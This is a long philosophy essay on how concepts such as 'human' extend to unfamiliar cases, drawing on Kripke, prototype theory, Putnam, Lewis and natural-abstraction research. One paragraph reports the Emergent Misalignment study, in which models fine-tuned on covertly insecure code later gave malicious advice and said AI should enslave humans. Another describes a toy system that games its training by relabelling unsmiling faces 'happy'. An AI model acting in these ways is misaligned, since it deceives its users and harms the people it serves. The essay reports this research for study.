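People often agree in their judgments of one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest.

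### Kripke's objection

Kripke rejected simplicity as an answer to his sceptic for a different reason, which is that simplicity can help someone choose between hypotheses about a fact but can't supply the fact. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a course handout on his argument, explains this with his example of electrons. Physicists can't observe electrons directly, so they treat simplicity as a guide to the truth and accept the simplest hypothesis that explains their observations. A higher being who could see electrons would not need the guide. Kripke's speaker is like that higher being, since the sceptic gives her access to all the facts.

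The best reply is that simplicity might be part of what makes it true that she means plus. *The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams 2005) develops a view called interpretationism, on which the best theory of a language fixes what its words mean. If simplicity helps make a theory the best one, then "plus" means addition partly because that interpretation is simpler. Simplicity would then be like points in a sports league, where having the most points makes a team champion rather than being evidence of some hidden fact about who the champion is.

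I think taking the simplest extension would answer Kripke if there were a single correct measure of simplicity, but simplicity depends on the choice of language, and that problem is harder to dismiss here than in science. If one language makes addition simpler and another makes quaddition simpler, an interpretationist has to say which language counts and why. Even then, two interpretations of "human" might be equally good on the chosen measure. The interpretationist could coherently accept that it is indeterminate whether the word applies to Neanderthals, but then simplicity would not have settled how the concept extends to them.

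### Wright's objection

Crispin Wright (2012) distinguishes the question of how a person can tell which rule she used to follow from the question of how she can tell what the rule she grasps requires of her now. His objection to simplicity concerns how people know their own meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that speakers don't proceed "by inference to the best semantic explanation" of their previous uses. A woman asked for 68 + 57 just knows that 125 agrees with what she meant, without reviewing her past sums, listing the functions that fit them and choosing the simplest. People also usually accept her word about what she means, though she has no special authority about which hypotheses are simple.

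A defender of simplicity can reply that what makes something true may differ from how people know it. Someone can tell that a drink is sweet without knowing the chemistry that makes it sweet. The defender can also easily explain part of a speaker's authority about what she means. If simplicity makes her word "plus" mean addition, the word also means addition when she uses it to report her meaning. So when she says "by 'plus' I mean plus", she will be right without having compared any hypotheses.

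This explains only a small part of what she knows, because she could say the same about "human" without knowing whether it covers Neanderthals. But Wright's objection is also weaker in unfamiliar cases like this. People do stop and compare interpretations when they meet a surrogate mother or imagine a surviving Neanderthal, and they don't claim to know the answer at once. So the way people know their own meanings is a much stronger reason to doubt that simplicity explains familiar uses than to doubt that it could help with new ones.

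### What learners actually do

Some evidence suggests that people find simple concepts easier to learn. The psychologist Jacob Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, taught people concepts built from a few features with two values each. He measured a concept's complexity by the number of feature terms in the shortest logical formula for it. "Red" has one term, while "red and smooth, or blue and furred" has four. People generally made more mistakes on concepts with longer formulas. But Feldman had chosen the features himself, so his participants didn't have to decide which terms to treat as basic. He also measured how well they learned a concept from its examples and non-examples, not how they would extend it to a new kind of object.

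Language models sometimes adopt a much broader rule than their training seems to call for. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. When asked about things unrelated to programming, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. "Write insecure code" and "act maliciously" both fitted the examples, but the second rule applies to many more situations. Training on the same kind of code did not have this broad effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Malice may have been the simpler rule for a model that had already learned a lot about malicious people, but the researchers did not measure the description length of either rule.

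Neither study shows that the simplest extension is the correct one. Learners who prefer the same kinds of rules will tend to extend a concept the same way, which helps explain why people rarely disagree about ordinary new cases. But they could all be making the same mistake. Nobody would say that a model had correctly extended its coding examples by recommending the enslavement of humans, however natural that step was for the model. Inferring a concept's correct extension from how learners extend it requires a further premise, such as that correctness depends on what the concept's users would accept.

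Simplicity doesn't settle whether "human" applies to surviving Neanderthals. It excludes candidates such as "human, except for people born after next Tuesday", but leaves two serious ones. "Member of *Homo sapiens*" is short in a vocabulary that takes biological species as basic, and on the usual classification it leaves Neanderthals out. "Member of a people who care for one another and teach their children" is also fairly short in a vocabulary that takes ways of living as basic, and it could well include them.

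## Going by likeness to the cases the concept was learned from

People who see an unfamiliar animal compare it with the cats they already know and call it a cat if it is similar enough. They rarely compare whole candidate extensions, as choosing the simplest one would require. So perhaps a concept applies to a new case when that case is more like the positive learned cases than the negative ones. One psychological theory of such comparisons includes a formula that gives an answer for any object whose features we can list.

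### Prototypes and stored examples

Many theories once treated a concept as a definition, a list of features shared by all its members and nothing else. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that many everyday concepts have no such list. *Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert, 2020) illustrates her view with birds. People expect a bird to fly, perch in trees and have feathers and wings, but penguins and ostriches can't fly, and kiwis don't have ordinary wings. All birds hatch from eggs, but so do other animals. Rosch proposed that people organise such a concept around a *prototype*, its most representative example, and decide whether something belongs by how similar it is to the prototype.

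Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, describes a 1968 experiment that introduced the idea. Posner and Keele made two patterns, each of nine randomly scattered dots, then sorted other patterns into two classes by which original they resembled more. People learned the classes fairly easily and could then classify the two originals, which they had never seen.

In 1978, Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed that people instead store the individual examples, or *exemplars*, and compare a new object with each of them. This also explains the dot experiment, because an original pattern resembles many of the stored ones. But the two theories can make different predictions about unusual members. Under the prototype theory, someone who has seen nine robins and one penguin would have a prototype much like a robin, which is little help in recognising a second penguin. If she has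 stored the first penguin as an exemplar, she can recognise the second because it matches the first almost perfectly.

Psychologists still disagree about how much of human classification works this way. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that comparison with stored examples can explain many results that others had attributed to rules or prototypes. Hampton reports that learners in such experiments fall into three groups, depending partly on whether a simple rule exists. Some test rules, some memorise examples and compare new objects with them, and some learn nothing.

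### Nosofsky's formula

In 1986 Robert Nosofsky extended Medin and Schaffer's theory into the *generalised context model*. Suppose a learner has stored one rube, which is red, smooth, cubic and dark, and one blegg, which is blue, furred, egg-shaped and glowing. She now meets an object that is red, furred, egg-shaped and dark, and so shares two features with each.

The model first measures the distance between the new object and each stored one. Every feature k has an attention weight w_k, and the weights add up to 1. For features with two values, the distance d is the sum of the weights of the features on which the objects differ. Similarity then falls exponentially with distance:

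s = e^(−c·d)

Here c is the learner's sensitivity, or how sharply she distinguishes objects that differ. The probability that she will call the new object a rube is its similarity to the rube divided by its total similarity to both:

P(rube) = s(rube) / (s(rube) + s(blegg))

Suppose that c is 2, and that colour has a weight of 0.7 and the other features 0.1 each. The object differs from the rube in texture and shape, so its distance from the rube is 0.2 and the similarity is e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. It differs from the blegg in colour and glow, so that distance is 0.8 and the similarity is e^(−1.6), or about 0.20. The probability of "rube" is 0.67/(0.67 + 0.20), or about 0.77. If texture has the weight of 0.7 instead, the two distances swap and the probability drops to about 0.23.

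| Weights | Distance to rube | Distance to blegg | New object: P(rube) | Another ordinary rube: P(rube) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on colour, 0.1 on each of the rest | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 on each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 on texture, 0.1 on each of the rest | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

The last column is the same in every row because rubes and bleggs differ in all four features. However the learner divides her attention, an ordinary rube is at distance 0 from the stored rube and distance 1 from the stored blegg. As with Armstrong's weighted rewards, we can't infer anything about the weights from the learned cases, yet the weights alone determine which answer she favours for the new object. c affects only how consistently she gives that answer.

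*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* credits Nosofsky with noticing that, because similarity falls exponentially with distance, adding distances amounts to multiplying similarities, as in Medin and Schaffer's original theory. Each mismatch with a weight of 0.1 multiplies the similarity by about 0.82, and one with a weight of 0.7 multiplies it by about 0.25. One heavily weighted mismatch can therefore make two objects dissimilar even if they match in every other way.

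The formula predicts what a learner will say, but that doesn't yet give the word an extension. An object that she would call a rube 77% of the time isn't 77% a rube. *Lexical Meaning, Concepts, and the Metasemantics of Predicates* (Glanzberg 2018) argues more generally that concepts are mental representations with a very different structure from an extension. The encyclopedia article *Prototype theory* summarises a related finding from the philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis that people rate robins as "birdier" than ostriches but also say that being a bird is all or nothing. So anyone who wants likeness to fix an extension has to add a rule, such as applying the word whenever the probability is above one half. Justifying the weights is much harder than stating such a rule.

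### Likeness in what respect?

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until someone specifies in what respect. At an airport, a bystander may group the luggage by colour and shape, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination and owner, and none of them is wrong about which bags are alike. Goodman also described three glasses of liquid. Two are colourless and look most alike, but one contains water and the other hydrochloric acid. The third contains water turned red by a drop of vegetable dye, so a thirsty person would group it with the plain water.

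Satosi Watanabe proved that counting the properties things share can't show which things are more similar if every property counts equally. His result is known as the *ugly duckling theorem* because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The proof only requires counting. The four features of rubes and bleggs allow sixteen types of object. Treat a property as any way of dividing these types into those that have it and those that lack it, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 properties. A property that a rube and a blegg share must include both of them and may include or exclude each of the other fourteen types, so they share 2^14 = 16,384 properties. The same calculation applies to a rube and a red, furred, dark cube, or to any other two types, so every pair shares exactly 16,384 properties.

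Most of these properties are absurd, but counting only colour, texture, shape and glow is still a choice, because other sets of four features describe the same objects just as completely. Call an object "matched" if it is either red and smooth or blue and furred, and "mismatched" otherwise. Anyone who knows an object's colour and whether it is matched can work out its texture, so matching can replace texture in the list. With the original four features, the red, furred, dark egg shares two with the rube and two with the blegg. Rubes and bleggs are both matched, whereas the egg is mismatched, so if matching replaces texture, the egg still shares redness and darkness with the rube but only its shape with the blegg. If matching replaces colour instead, the egg shares two features with the blegg and only one with the rube.

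Nobody would learn an odd word like "matched" before "furred", but its oddness isn't a fact about how many features the objects share. As with description length, counting shared features gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen which terms are basic.

Amos Tversky found in 1977 that people's judgments of similarity also vary with the other items in the comparison. He asked one group which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, and 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When he replaced Poland with Norway for another group, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary, although Austria and Sweden were as alike as before. Poland and Hungary were both communist at the time, so politics was a natural way to divide the first list. With Norway on the list, geography was more natural.

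Tversky also found that judgments of similarity depend on the direction of comparison. Almost everyone preferred to say that North Korea was similar to China rather than that China was similar to North Korea. He suggested that people give more weight to the distinctive features of the thing they are describing than to those of the thing they compare it with. Nosofsky's basic formula can't represent this, since the distance between two objects is the same in both directions.

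### Can people's standards supply the respects?

In "Respects for Similarity" (1993), Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner replied that Goodman had overlooked how much the act of comparing things helps select the respects in which they are judged similar. In one of their studies, people described an ambiguous drawing as having three prongs or four, depending on which figure they were comparing it with. Nobody had told them to attend to prongs. They found that respect by lining up the parts of the two figures. If comparison works this systematically, judgments of similarity have content even when nobody states a respect in advance.

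This seems right as an account of how people judge similarity, and it answers the charge that such judgments are empty. But Tversky's results were systematic too. To judge whether a new case falls under a concept, someone still has to choose what to compare it with, and different respects may matter depending on that choice. Medin and his colleagues explain why each comparison leads to its answer, but they don't show that one of these answers is the correct extension.

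W. V. Quine, in "Natural Kinds" (1969), appealed instead to standards of likeness that people are born with. A child could never learn "yellow" from examples unless some things already seemed more alike to her than others. Natural selection could have favoured standards that lead to correct predictions, because creatures that consistently expect the wrong things tend to die young. This explains why children learn "green" and not "grue".

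However, Quine didn't think our innate standards of likeness were always right. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo. If people should give up their first impression of likeness when they learn more zoology, that impression isn't what makes an extension correct. Innate standards also help least when a new case resembles the learned ones in some natural respects and differs in others, as a Neanderthal does.

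### How the concept was taught

The weights might instead come from the learner's history. Suppose Anna learned "rube" and "blegg" by looking at the objects under bright light, while Ben learned the words by feeling the objects in a bag and saw them only later. Both can now sort every rube and blegg correctly. But Anna has learned to attend mostly to colour and Ben mostly to texture, so she will probably call the red, furred, dark egg a rube and he a blegg.

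The same can happen with real words. One child might learn "human" at the zoo, where people are contrasted with other animals, and another from stories about robots and ghosts. Both children call their neighbours human, but the zoo draws the first child's attention to bodies, while the stories draw the second's to whether someone is alive and has a body at all.

Computer models of learning show how this could work. Kruschke's ALCOVE, a program based on Nosofsky's model, learns the attention weights from the task by working out which of its dimensions are most relevant. If colour predicts the answer and texture doesn't, the program increases the weight on colour. It doesn't look for new dimensions.

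The question is then whether Anna's history makes her answer correct or only explains why she gives it. Her teaching can be evidence about what is correct. If her teacher had shown her a rube beside an otherwise identical blue cube and said that only the red one was a rube, Anna would have learned something about how other people use the word. But the contrast would be evidence because the teacher knew the word. The light and the bag are not evidence in this way, since nobody chose them to convey what "rube" means.

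In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes a toy example in which a system's training history explains its mistake. The system learns from pictures of smiling faces with "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with "sad" written on them. Later it can change the text, and it produces unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them. If lettering is easier for the system to detect than a smile, that would explain why it gave the text so much weight. But if its designers wanted smiles, its training doesn't make the unsmiling pictures correct.

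A person's own history also makes a poor standard for a shared word. If Anna's history made her use of "rube" correct and Ben's made his correct, they would be using two different concepts, and so wouldn't be disagreeing when she calls the new object a rube and he denies it. That might be true of a word they had invented, but it is hard to accept for "human" when two people are arguing about who has human rights.

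Hampton distinguishes concepts grounded in physical and social reality, in the practices of a linguistic community, and in personal experience, and argues that each can be right or wrong in its own way. The case for letting personal history decide how a concept applies is strongest when the concept is grounded in personal experience, such as one person's private sense of which music is cosy, because there may be nothing else for her to get right. But she can't settle whether a spider is an insect by recalling how she learned the words.

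### Open texture and prototypes

Prototype theory might also explain why hard new cases arise. In *Open texture and the reconsideration of the structure of concepts* (*Linguistics and Philosophy*, 2026), Cibotaru argues that it makes sense of Waismann's notion of open texture. On her account, a concept works through a prototype whose application remains indeterminate and flexible, so people can always encounter a case that challenges the concept's familiar use. This flexibility also lets them use old words creatively for new kinds of experience. Waismann limited open texture to most empirical concepts, but Cibotaru argues that it would extend to most concepts, and perhaps all, if non-empirical concepts also work through prototypes.

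Zeifert had made a similar comparison with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who adapted Waismann's idea to rules of law. Hart's doubtful cases share some features with the plain ones and lack others, as do the less typical members of a category in prototype theory. Zeifert concludes that Hart anticipated the theory.

The comparison works well for objects that are a moderate distance from a prototype, but less well for the unforeseen cases that interested Waismann. Given fixed features and weights, Nosofsky's formula returns a number for every object, and the only doubtful objects are those with a probability near one half, which looks like ordinary vagueness. One of Waismann's own examples is a being that looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only one span tall, about the width of a spread hand. Every man that speakers had met was far taller, so they had never needed to decide how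 much such a difference in height should count. The case is difficult for that reason, not because the being is halfway between a man and something else.

So open texture seems to come from unsettled weights more than from prototypes themselves. Cibotaru can reply that her claim that a prototype's application is indeterminate already covers this. But then likeness to the prototype doesn't settle the new case, and prototype theory explains why.

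### The Neanderthals again

Being more like a concept's positive cases than its negative ones doesn't show that something is similar enough to fall under the concept. Surviving Neanderthals would be more like living people than like chimpanzees or dogs in most respects, which seems at first to favour counting them as human. But this comparison depends on which animals speakers happen to have met. A chimpanzee is more like a person than like a dog in many respects, so someone who had met only people and dogs might have to conclude that chimpanzees are human.

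The answer also depends on the weights. Suppose only four features matter: belonging to *Homo sapiens*, walking upright, cooking food and wearing clothes. Living people have all four, chimpanzees have none, and we assume the surviving Neanderthals have all but the first. With equal weights and a sensitivity of 2, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a speaker will call a Neanderthal human. If species has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the probability is about 0.31. This change in weights doesn't affect the probability for living people or for chimpanzees.

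Someone who learned "human" from a biology textbook might judge new cases mostly by species, while someone who learned it from living among people might give more weight to how an individual lives. Their histories would explain why they disagree about the Neanderthals' rights, but neither could justify her weighting just by describing how she came to have it.

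## Letting the structure of the world fix the extension

If a speaker's history can't justify how she applies "human" to a new case, perhaps the things she learned the word from can. On this view, people introduce a word by pointing at samples, and whatever the samples really have in common determines what else the word applies to. Speakers don't need to know what that is. People talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and they sometimes applied the word to things that weren't gold.

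### Twin Earth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this view in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound from H₂O that looks and tastes the same and quenches thirst just as well. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An Earthling and his double on Twin Earth would have had the same mental images and used the word "water" in the same way. Putnam still thought that the Earthling's word applied only to H₂O and his double's only to XYZ, so the Earthling would have been mistaken if he had visited Twin Earth and called the liquid in its rivers water.

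On Putnam's account, something is water if it is the same liquid as the samples around the speaker. This deals with the error problem that troubled dispositionalists, because speakers' dispositions don't fix the extension, so even a whole community can misapply its own word.

But any sample belongs to many kinds at once. A glass of tap water is a sample of H₂O, of liquid, of things people drink and of a weak solution of minerals. The phrase "same liquid" rules out some of these kinds but leaves open how alike two liquids must be. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, freezes at nearly 4 °C and is poisonous in large amounts. It is the same liquid as the samples if only the chemical elements matter, but not if the isotopes matter too. Putnam accepted that two samples are the same liquid when they agree in *important* physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests.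 So the structure of the world only partly fixes the extension, which also depends on which likenesses matter to people.

### Jade, whales and planets

Putnam himself noticed that "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different chemical compositions. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), Joseph LaPorte treats the history of the word as a real-life Twin Earth. Chinese craftsmen had carved nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite began to arrive from Burma in quantity in the eighteenth century. If the old samples had already settled what "jade" applied to, it would have been a mistake to call the new stone jade. But people accepted it as jade, and nobody now thinks they were wrong. LaPorte concludes that the earlier use of the word had left open whether it applied to jadeite.

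LaPorte argues that in cases like the reclassification of whales, scientists made a word's meaning more precise and then described the result as a discovery. Schoolbooks describe the discovery that whales are not fish. Zoologists did discover a great deal about whales, such as how they breathe and feed their young, and Linnaeus moved them from the fishes to the mammals in 1758. But earlier speakers who called every finned sea creature a fish had not committed themselves to grouping animals by anatomy or by ancestry. By ancestry, lungfish are closer to cows than to salmon, so the smallest complete branch of the family tree that contains both lungfish and salmon also contains cows and whales. "Fish" could have come to mean sea creatures with fins, that whole branch, or the branch without its land-living members and their descendants.

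Astronomers decided in public what "planet" would apply to. In 2005 they announced the discovery of Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune that seemed to be larger than Pluto. In 2006 a committee of the International Astronomical Union proposed defining a planet as any round body that orbits a star and isn't itself a star or a moon, which would have raised the number of planets from nine to twelve. The members who voted in Prague that August added that a planet must have cleared its neighbourhood of other bodies, which left eight. Both definitions marked real differences between bodies in the solar system, and no further observation of Pluto would have shown which definition matched what "planet" had meant all along.

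A defender of Putnam can reply that these words changed their meaning. Perhaps "jade" used to mean nephrite, and people gave it a new sense when they extended it to jadeite. This is hard to refute, because the historical record would look the same whether they changed the word's meaning or filled a gap in it. But the defender needs some fact that made the old word mean nephrite alone rather than "tough, carvable green or white stone", and the samples fit both meanings. LaPorte's argument is also limited, because once speakers have settled on chemical composition as what matters, they can only discover whether a particular ring is gold, not decide it.

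### Lewis on naturalness

Lewis thought that the structure of the world could do more to determine a concept's extension. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he proposed that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are *perfectly natural*, and that others are less natural the longer their definitions are in terms of these. On his view, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances fit with what speakers say and do against the naturalness of the properties it assigns to their words. Description length left open which language to measure simplicity in, and Lewis's answer is the language whose basic words stand for perfectly natural properties.

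Green is more natural than grue, though far from perfectly natural. A definition of green in the terms of physics would be very long, but a definition of grue would be longer, because it would have to include the definition of green. Past use of "green" fits both properties equally well, so the word means the more natural one, green. For the same reason, "plus" means addition and not quus. Nobody has to know about naturalness for this to work, and the answer doesn't change if someone grows up with "grue" as a basic word.

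When fit and naturalness conflict, Lewis's proposal is less definite. Suppose that speakers in 1700 regularly called whales fish. An interpretation that includes whales fits more of what they said, while one that excludes them may assign a more natural property. Choosing between them requires knowing how much fit to give up for a given gain in naturalness, which Lewis did not specify. He could accept that some words are indeterminate for this reason, but then naturalness would not settle the cases that people argue about.

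Boghossian objects that the proposal is much less plausible for mathematics than for colours. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't. But functions don't reflect light or cause anything, so it is hard to see what it would mean for the world to contain a real likeness corresponding to addition but none corresponding to quus. A defender might say that mathematics has its own basic notions, such as "the next number", from which addition is easy to define. The defender then has to explain why those notions are natural, and the sceptic will propose others.

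Williams raises the opposite problem, that naturalness can favour an absurd interpretation. Logicians can reinterpret any consistent theory as a theory about numbers. If we reinterpret everything people believe this way, "cat" stands for one set of numbers, "sleeps" for another, and all the beliefs come out true. These sets may also have shorter definitions in arithmetic than "cat" has in terms of particles, so if arithmetical properties are highly natural, Lewis's proposal could favour this interpretation over the ordinary one. His proposal can rule out quus only if mathematical properties are natural, but then it may not be able to keep "cat" from meaning a set of numbers.

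The obvious repair is to require that words be causally connected to what they stand for. Numbers don't cause anyone to say "cat", so this rules out Williams's interpretation. But it doesn't settle whether a word stands for members of *Homo sapiens* or for members of a people who care for one another and teach their children, because so far these have been the same individuals, and speakers have had the same contact with both.

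It is also doubtful whether "happiness" stands for anything natural enough to fix the word's reference. Pleasure, satisfaction with one's life and getting what one wants usually go together, and each would need an enormously long definition in the terms of physics. Some pattern of brain chemistry might be easier to define. If so, choosing the most natural referent would favour counting a placid, permanently drugged person as happy, which many users of the word would reject. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons use their "Moral Twin Earth" thought experiment to argue that moral words don't get their reference from the world in the way Putnam describes.

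### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed another way the world might fix concepts. A litre of gas contains more than 10²² molecules, but almost none of the detail about them affects anything on the other side of the room. Only a short summary, which includes the temperature and pressure, matters there. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, in most of the world only a few such summaries carry the information relevant at a distance. Very different learners should then form roughly the same concepts, because these are the only useful ones.

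This hypothesis would help explain how children learn words. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear it. They then ask when one learner can be certain that another has a counterpart of her concept. Their answer concerns *latents*, variables that a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what she does observe. If X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the world that she can observe, a latent Λ is *natural* when it meets two conditions:

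- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions for two well-separated portions of the gas. Someone can measure it accurately from either portion, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the details of the other.

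Suppose that Anna and Ben make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Anna's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Ben's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If Anna's latent is natural, it can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂, so it belongs to what they have in common, all of which has to pass through Ben's latent. For the "only if" part, Ben could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each meets the mediation condition trivially, so Anna's latent must be a function of each of them. If both latents are natural, each learner can translate the other's exactly.

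This result is impressive because it requires no agreement about how the world works beyond the shared predictions. Its assumptions are still demanding, since Anna and Ben must divide the world into the same two parts and agree on how likely every combination is. A natural latent must also exist, and Wentworth and Lorell say that one doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from either part alone and accounts for everything that connects the two parts.

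In the example of rubes and bleggs, let X₁ be an object's colour and X₂ its texture. If half the objects are rubes and half are bleggs, "rube or blegg" is an exact natural latent. Anna works it out from colour and Ben from texture, and they always agree. Now suppose 1% of objects are of a new, mixed kind, half of them red and furred and half blue and smooth. There is no longer an exact natural latent, but colour and texture are each a very good approximation to one. Knowing an object's texture leaves on average only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about its colour, out of a possible 1 bit. By this measure Anna and Ben still have almost the same concept, but they disagree about every mixed object.

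The theorem also covers approximate latents, but its guarantee then holds only on average, and new cases are rare by definition. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. On average, the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. Most of that average comes from the rare coins that are very nearly fair, for which the uncertainty is about a full bit.

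### Do AI models converge on the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence from AI models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) claims that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. A model represents each input as a long list of numbers, and inputs with similar lists are *neighbours*. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, found each picture's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its caption's ten nearest according to a language model, and counted how many captioned pictures appeared in both sets. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

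In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) question how much this shows. Larger models score higher on many measures of similarity even when their representations are unrelated. Their representations are longer lists of numbers, which raises the similarity expected by chance, and they have more layers, which gives researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues randomly paired pictures with the wrong captions, measured the remaining similarity and rescaled the real scores accordingly. The correlation with the language models' capability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour matching. The researchers concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

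Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then tested neighbour matching on far larger collections. On average, vision and language models shared 13.5% of an item's ten nearest neighbours when there were 1,024 items to choose from, but only 0.8% when there were 15 million. In a small collection, a picture of a car and its caption may share another car as a neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model can place the car nearest to one in the same pose, and the language model can place it nearest to one of the same make. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of input still agreed on 35% to 62% of neighbours in the large collections. Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text yield the same broad categories but organise the details differently.

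These results conflict less than they seem to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the studies apply tests of different strictness to similar models. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, so the same test becomes stricter as the collection grows. The paper also attributes part of the change that Gröger and colleagues found to their correction for choosing the best layers, and it treats convergence in overall structure as an open question. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 language models with one another and found a similar pattern. The correlation between the models' similarity rankings was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 when the comparison was limited to the closest neighbours.

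People and machines rarely disagree about ordinary cats, partly because they agree on broad categories, but hard new cases usually depend on finer distinctions. The vision model and the language model that form different concepts of a car resemble Goodman's bystander and pilot, who sort the same luggage differently, each correctly by their own criterion.

Models might also converge because they share training data, rather than because of the structure of the world. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports experiments with several types of model, in which those with more training data in common generally developed more similar representations. Today's large models learn from much the same internet data, which reflects the categories people already use. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises philosophical objections to inferring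 a single underlying reality from observed convergence.

### From familiar cases to new ones

Even perfect agreement between two models on familiar inputs would not guarantee agreement on new ones, because models can have the same structure on one range of inputs and differ elsewhere (*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, 2026). Wu and Khosla found that their models agreed less when the inputs were lists of words or nonsense sentences. However, *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that a simple translation between two models' representations, fitted on Wikipedia articles or film reviews, still worked fairly well for classifying news stories and questions. This is evidence that agreement can carry over to other data, but news stories are new only in topic, and they don't separate features that had always occurred together.

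Models can also agree about unfamiliar inputs and be wrong. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models that represent molecules, materials and proteins. On materials like those in their training data, the models that predicted energies well had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from one another. On large molecules unlike anything most of them had seen, nearly all performed badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information and had all missed the same important features. Their agreement did not show that they had found the natural way to extend their concepts.

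Physics offers the best examples of concepts whose extension to new situations the world seems to fix. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggested why physical concepts tend to have a single successor. Extrapolation is easy when the old concepts approximate something in the more fundamental theory, because "the extrapolation is already there, in a sense".

Temperature is both Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent and Armstrong's example of a concept with two successors. These claims are compatible because which latent is natural depends on which parts of the world someone wants to connect. The physicist's temperature summarises what different portions of a gas have in common, but a study of how people feel and behave in different rooms might instead need felt heat, which also depends on humidity and wind.

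### Which kind are the Neanderthals?

Among living creatures, "human" looks like an excellent natural latent. Anatomy, DNA and language each separate people from chimpanzees, so anyone who knows one can predict the others. But the gap is this clear partly because every intermediate population has died out. If Neanderthals had survived, these features might not all put the boundary in the same place.

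Biology does not clearly settle whether Neanderthals are the same kind of creature as the people from whom speakers learned the word, because biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species, and these can give different answers. Ernst Mayr defined a species as a group of populations that can interbreed and are reproductively isolated from other groups. Neanderthals and modern humans did interbreed, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get one or two per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, which is a reason to count both as one species. Other definitions look for a separately evolving lineage, or for a group with distinctive inherited features. Neanderthals are probably a separate species on these definitions, because the two lineages had been largely separate for about half a million years and had visibly different skulls.

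Each definition of a species picks out something real, and biologists choose among them according to what they are studying. The samples don't determine which definition to use, because living people belong to the same species under all of them. Even if biologists agreed on one definition, someone would still have to show that "human" in "human rights" refers to a species. It might instead refer to beings with a certain kind of mind or social life, a real similarity that the same samples also share.

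## Asking what competent users would say on reflection

If biology can't show whether "human" in "human rights" refers to a species, perhaps the people who use the phrase can. Their first answers may be hasty or ill-informed, so this approach goes by their idealised verdicts. In general form, the criterion is:

x is C if and only if suitable users, under suitable conditions, would judge x to be C.

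Like dispositionalism, this criterion appeals to what speakers would say, but it is meant to separate their correct uses from their mistakes. Philosophers already rely on something like it to test other criteria. For example, Putnam's evidence that "water" doesn't apply to XYZ was that people who think through his Twin Earth story tend to agree with him.

### Versions of the criterion

In 1989, Mark Johnston introduced the term *response-dependent* for concepts connected in this way to people's responses. Colours are the standard example. Something is red if and only if it would look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. Johnston required an informative description of the people and the conditions, so "people who can tell what is red" would not qualify.

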